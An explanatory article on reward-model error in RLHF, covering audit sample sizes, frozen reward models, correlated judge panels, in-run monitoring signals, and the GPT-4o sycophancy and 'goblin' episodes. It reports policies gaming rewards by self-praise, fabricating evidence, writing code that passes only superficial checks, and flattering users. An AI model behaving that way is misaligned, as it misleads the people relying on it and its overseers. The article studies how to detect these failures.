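This measure uses only new credits, so it separates what the policy is learning now from what it could already do. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. The policy trained with that judge peaked at update 200 on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. The training reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it never indicated that training should stop.

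### How many comparisons does an audit need?

Suppose annotators agreed with the reward model on 70% of pairs at the start of training, and the developer wants to know if agreement on current responses has fallen to 65%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting such a fall (the power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With p₀ for the starting rate and p₁ for the lower one, the number of comparisons is

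n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

which comes to about 675. A ten-point fall would need only about 170, and a two-point fall about 4,200. The formula treats the 70% as exactly known. If it comes from an earlier audit of the same size, each audit needs about 1,380 comparisons. Even that is small beside the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had for their final models.

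Inconsistent annotators make a fall in the reward model's accuracy look smaller than it is. If an annotator strays from a settled preference one time in five, a fall in agreement from 70% to 65% means that the reward model picks the settled favourite 75% of the time, down from 83%. Detecting that change takes about 675 comparisons, but would take only about 170 with perfectly consistent annotators. Taking the majority of three labels per pair would cut the number of pairs to about 340 but raise the number of labels to about 1,020. For developers with plenty of prompts, it is therefore more efficient to label more pairs once each.

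Agreement can also fall without the reward model becoming less reliable. Training often makes a policy's responses more alike, and people are less consistent when they judge close pairs. To check for this, a second annotator can label the same pairs. If the two annotators also agree less often than they did at the start, the pairs have become harder.

The opposite failure is worse, because a small error in a consistent direction can change behaviour while barely affecting agreement with annotators. In the flattery example, overrating flattery by 0.1 doubled its rate at β = 0.1 but reversed the ranking of only 1.3% of pairs. The responses in those pairs are nearly tied, so annotators split almost evenly on them however the reward model ranks them. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula, overall agreement falls by about 0.03 percentage points, and a random audit would need more than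 15 million comparisons to detect the drop. An audit limited to pairs of equally good responses, only one of which flatters, would need about 3,100, but the developer would have to suspect flattery before running it.

Gui and colleagues point out that in best-of-64 selection, about half of the chosen responses come from the top 1% of scores, so an error confined to that 1% can do great damage while barely changing average accuracy. Their audit measures correctness only among the top-scoring responses, and it predicted on held-out data where limiting the number of sampled responses would help. They tested selection from a fixed policy, but policy training also favours high scores, so it makes sense to check extra pairs from the top of the range.

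### Why old responses are not enough

A frozen reward model has the same accuracy on a stored set of comparisons at every checkpoint, however much the policy's responses have changed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a reward model too simple to represent human preferences exactly will fit the responses it was trained on, and that a different fit would suit the policy's later responses.

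*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurately frozen reward models compare a policy's responses as the policy changes. The experiments used small models and artificial tasks, such as including as many words as possible from a fixed list, with a known formula supplying the true reward. The reward models were trained on 50,000 comparisons, then frozen and tested on pairs of responses from the changing policy. Their accuracy generally fell, and on some tasks it reached about 50%, no better than guessing. A reward model that was updated with new labels kept its accuracy, and the frozen model often did worse on the same responses, so the decline can't be due only to the pairs becoming harder.

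Gupta and Joshi cite an automatic checker that, without an answer key, rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. This compares different models, and they caution that there is little direct evidence from a single policy during training. For rubrics, the rising error rates under the weak medical and science judges are direct evidence of this kind. The steady gap in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* shows that error rates don't always worsen, at least over 100 updates.

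Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a checker's false positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. A developer deciding when to stop would also need measurements in between, because audits only at the start and at update 450 would have missed the peak at update 200.

### When the reference has the same blind spot

Judges on a panel tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much safer a panel is than a single judge. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and counted the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The formula for an effective number of members then gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. On a test of pairwise preferences, which is closer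 to what reward models do, the figure was 2.0.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem, since each of the three most correlated pairs contained judges from two different companies. At this level of correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 on the same kind of task. The models are no longer the newest, and every task had a short list of possible answers, so the 2.6 figure may not apply to judging long responses.

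Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) show in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* how an outside benchmark can miss a known error. They trained Qwen3-4B against a judge that gave a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as an answer that praised itself. They measured the clean score with a copy of the judge that gave no bonus. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the clean score stalled or fell.

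| Model | Instruction-following test | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Trained without the bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

Judged by Arena-Hard alone, a general benchmark on which a language model compares responses, the self-praising model was the best of the three. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares the reward model's preference for self-praise. They also found that policies learned a rewarded feature sooner if it already tended to appear in good responses, so the spread of such a feature could at first look like part of the improvement. This finding rests on only six cases and needs further testing.

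Human evaluators can be fooled too. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which human evaluators saw a 9.4-point improvement after RLHF, while a more reliable measure of correctness fell by 1.8. The policy had learned to fabricate evidence and to write code that passed superficial checks. More annotators with the same limited time would probably make the same mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that checking whether annotators agree doesn't remove a bias caused by their shared working conditions.

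The rubric may also be incomplete. Gupta and Joshi report that, even with the strong judge, rubric-based judges preferred Mahmoud and colleagues' trained policy, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. The rubrics mostly rewarded including particular content, and responses became more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. A judge that applied the rubrics more accurately would not have detected this decline, because the rubrics left those qualities out.

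### Signals from inside the run

Outside references cost money, so developers also watch quantities that training already produces. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests the KL divergence from the reference policy and disagreement within an ensemble of reward models as aids when labels for current responses are missing.

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, but not in which direction. If the reference policy agrees with the Sydney mistake 20% of the time, a divergence of about 0.105 could mean a rise to 40% or a fall to about 4%. A harmless change to the format of every response could produce a much larger value. A limit on KL divergence is useful if human audits of a similar earlier run have found the divergence at which true quality peaked, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that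 this point depends on the reward model.

A rising reward alone gives no warning of harmful drift, and ensemble disagreement misses errors that all the reward models share. Measuring a trait shows which way it is changing, but someone has to choose the trait first, so changes in unmeasured traits can go unnoticed.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that uses only the policy's own probabilities. They sample responses from the policy while it can see the rubric, then measure how much less probable those responses become when the rubric is hidden. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. Within each run, the signal's correlation with the panel's score was at least 0.91. Under the weak judges, both the signal and the panel's score stopped improving partway through the run. The signal can't detect a quality that the rubric omits, and ordinary preference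 fine-tuning has no rubric to show the policy.

Another easy check is to reword the policy's responses and score them again. Gupta and Joshi cite a policy that lost 43% of its reward gain this way, which suggests that much of the gain depended on style. This check would not catch flattery, which survives rewording.

Searching the training logs may help find traits that nobody has named. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads the prompts, responses and scores from a run and looks for the point where the policy began to exploit the judge. Gupta and Joshi report that the agent flagged all six exploited runs. Each run had one artificial bias with a large bonus, so weaker and overlapping biases would be a harder test.

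### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Several of these checks failed together when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The release began on 24 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. By 27 April, the company had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

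The update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

This could happen even when each signal seems reasonable alone. Suppose the primary signal scores agreeing with a user's mistake half a point lower than correcting it, while user ratings score agreeing one point higher. If user ratings get 20% of the weight, the combined reward still favours correction, and at β = 0.5 the agreement rate falls from 20% to 14%. If they get 50%, the rate rises from 20% to 29%. The combined reward favours agreement once user ratings get more than a third of the weight. OpenAI has not given its weights, so these numbers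 only illustrate the mechanism.

The company had tested the update in three ways:

- Offline tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy.
- In trials with a small number of users, the users seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though their hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

OpenAI released the model because of the positive user trials, and later called this the wrong decision. The trials collected fresh human judgments of the new model's responses, but they measured whether users liked the responses, using some of the same kinds of ratings that had gone into the reward. A bias towards agreement could therefore raise both the reward and the trial results. The experts applied a different standard, and of the three checks, only theirs gave a warning.

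In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its longer report, it said it would also build sycophancy tests into its release process, allow behaviour problems to block a release even when user trials looked good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases invite users to test models early. These changes make it easier to act on a warning, but they don't identify which part of the reward produced the behaviour.

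The public record supports reward error as a plausible and probably important contributor, but doesn't establish it as the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each of the changes "may have played a part". Neither report gives the score gap between agreeing and correcting responses, or describes a run without the new signal. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases. Shapira and colleagues, whose theory predicts sycophancy when agreement earns more reward, cite the episode as consistent with that theory but describe the evidence for such accounts as mostly observational. If reward error was responsible, it probably took the form of a consistent preference among users, which more ratings of the same kind would not have averaged out.

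### Goblins and the missing comparison

A later case involved a less serious trait but has better evidence. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 and became even more noticeable with GPT-5.4. Responses with the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

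OpenAI then compared responses to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for the responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. This comparison directly measures a reward gap on responses produced during training. Mentions also rose outside the condition that rewarded them, increasing by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them.

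OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the words from its training data. Because it did both, no one can tell from later models how much each change contributed. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4. Monitoring worked only after users and staff had noticed and named the habit.

The goblin case shows that a small reward preference can change a deployed model in ways its developers did not intend. This makes the reward explanation of the GPT-4o episode more believable, but it doesn't show that the same thing happened a year earlier. An equivalent test for GPT-4o would use each of the 2025 reward signals to score responses to the same prompts, some agreeing with the user and some correcting the user. It would then train matched policies with and without the user-rating signal. OpenAI's two reports on GPT-4o include neither the scores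 nor the training comparison.
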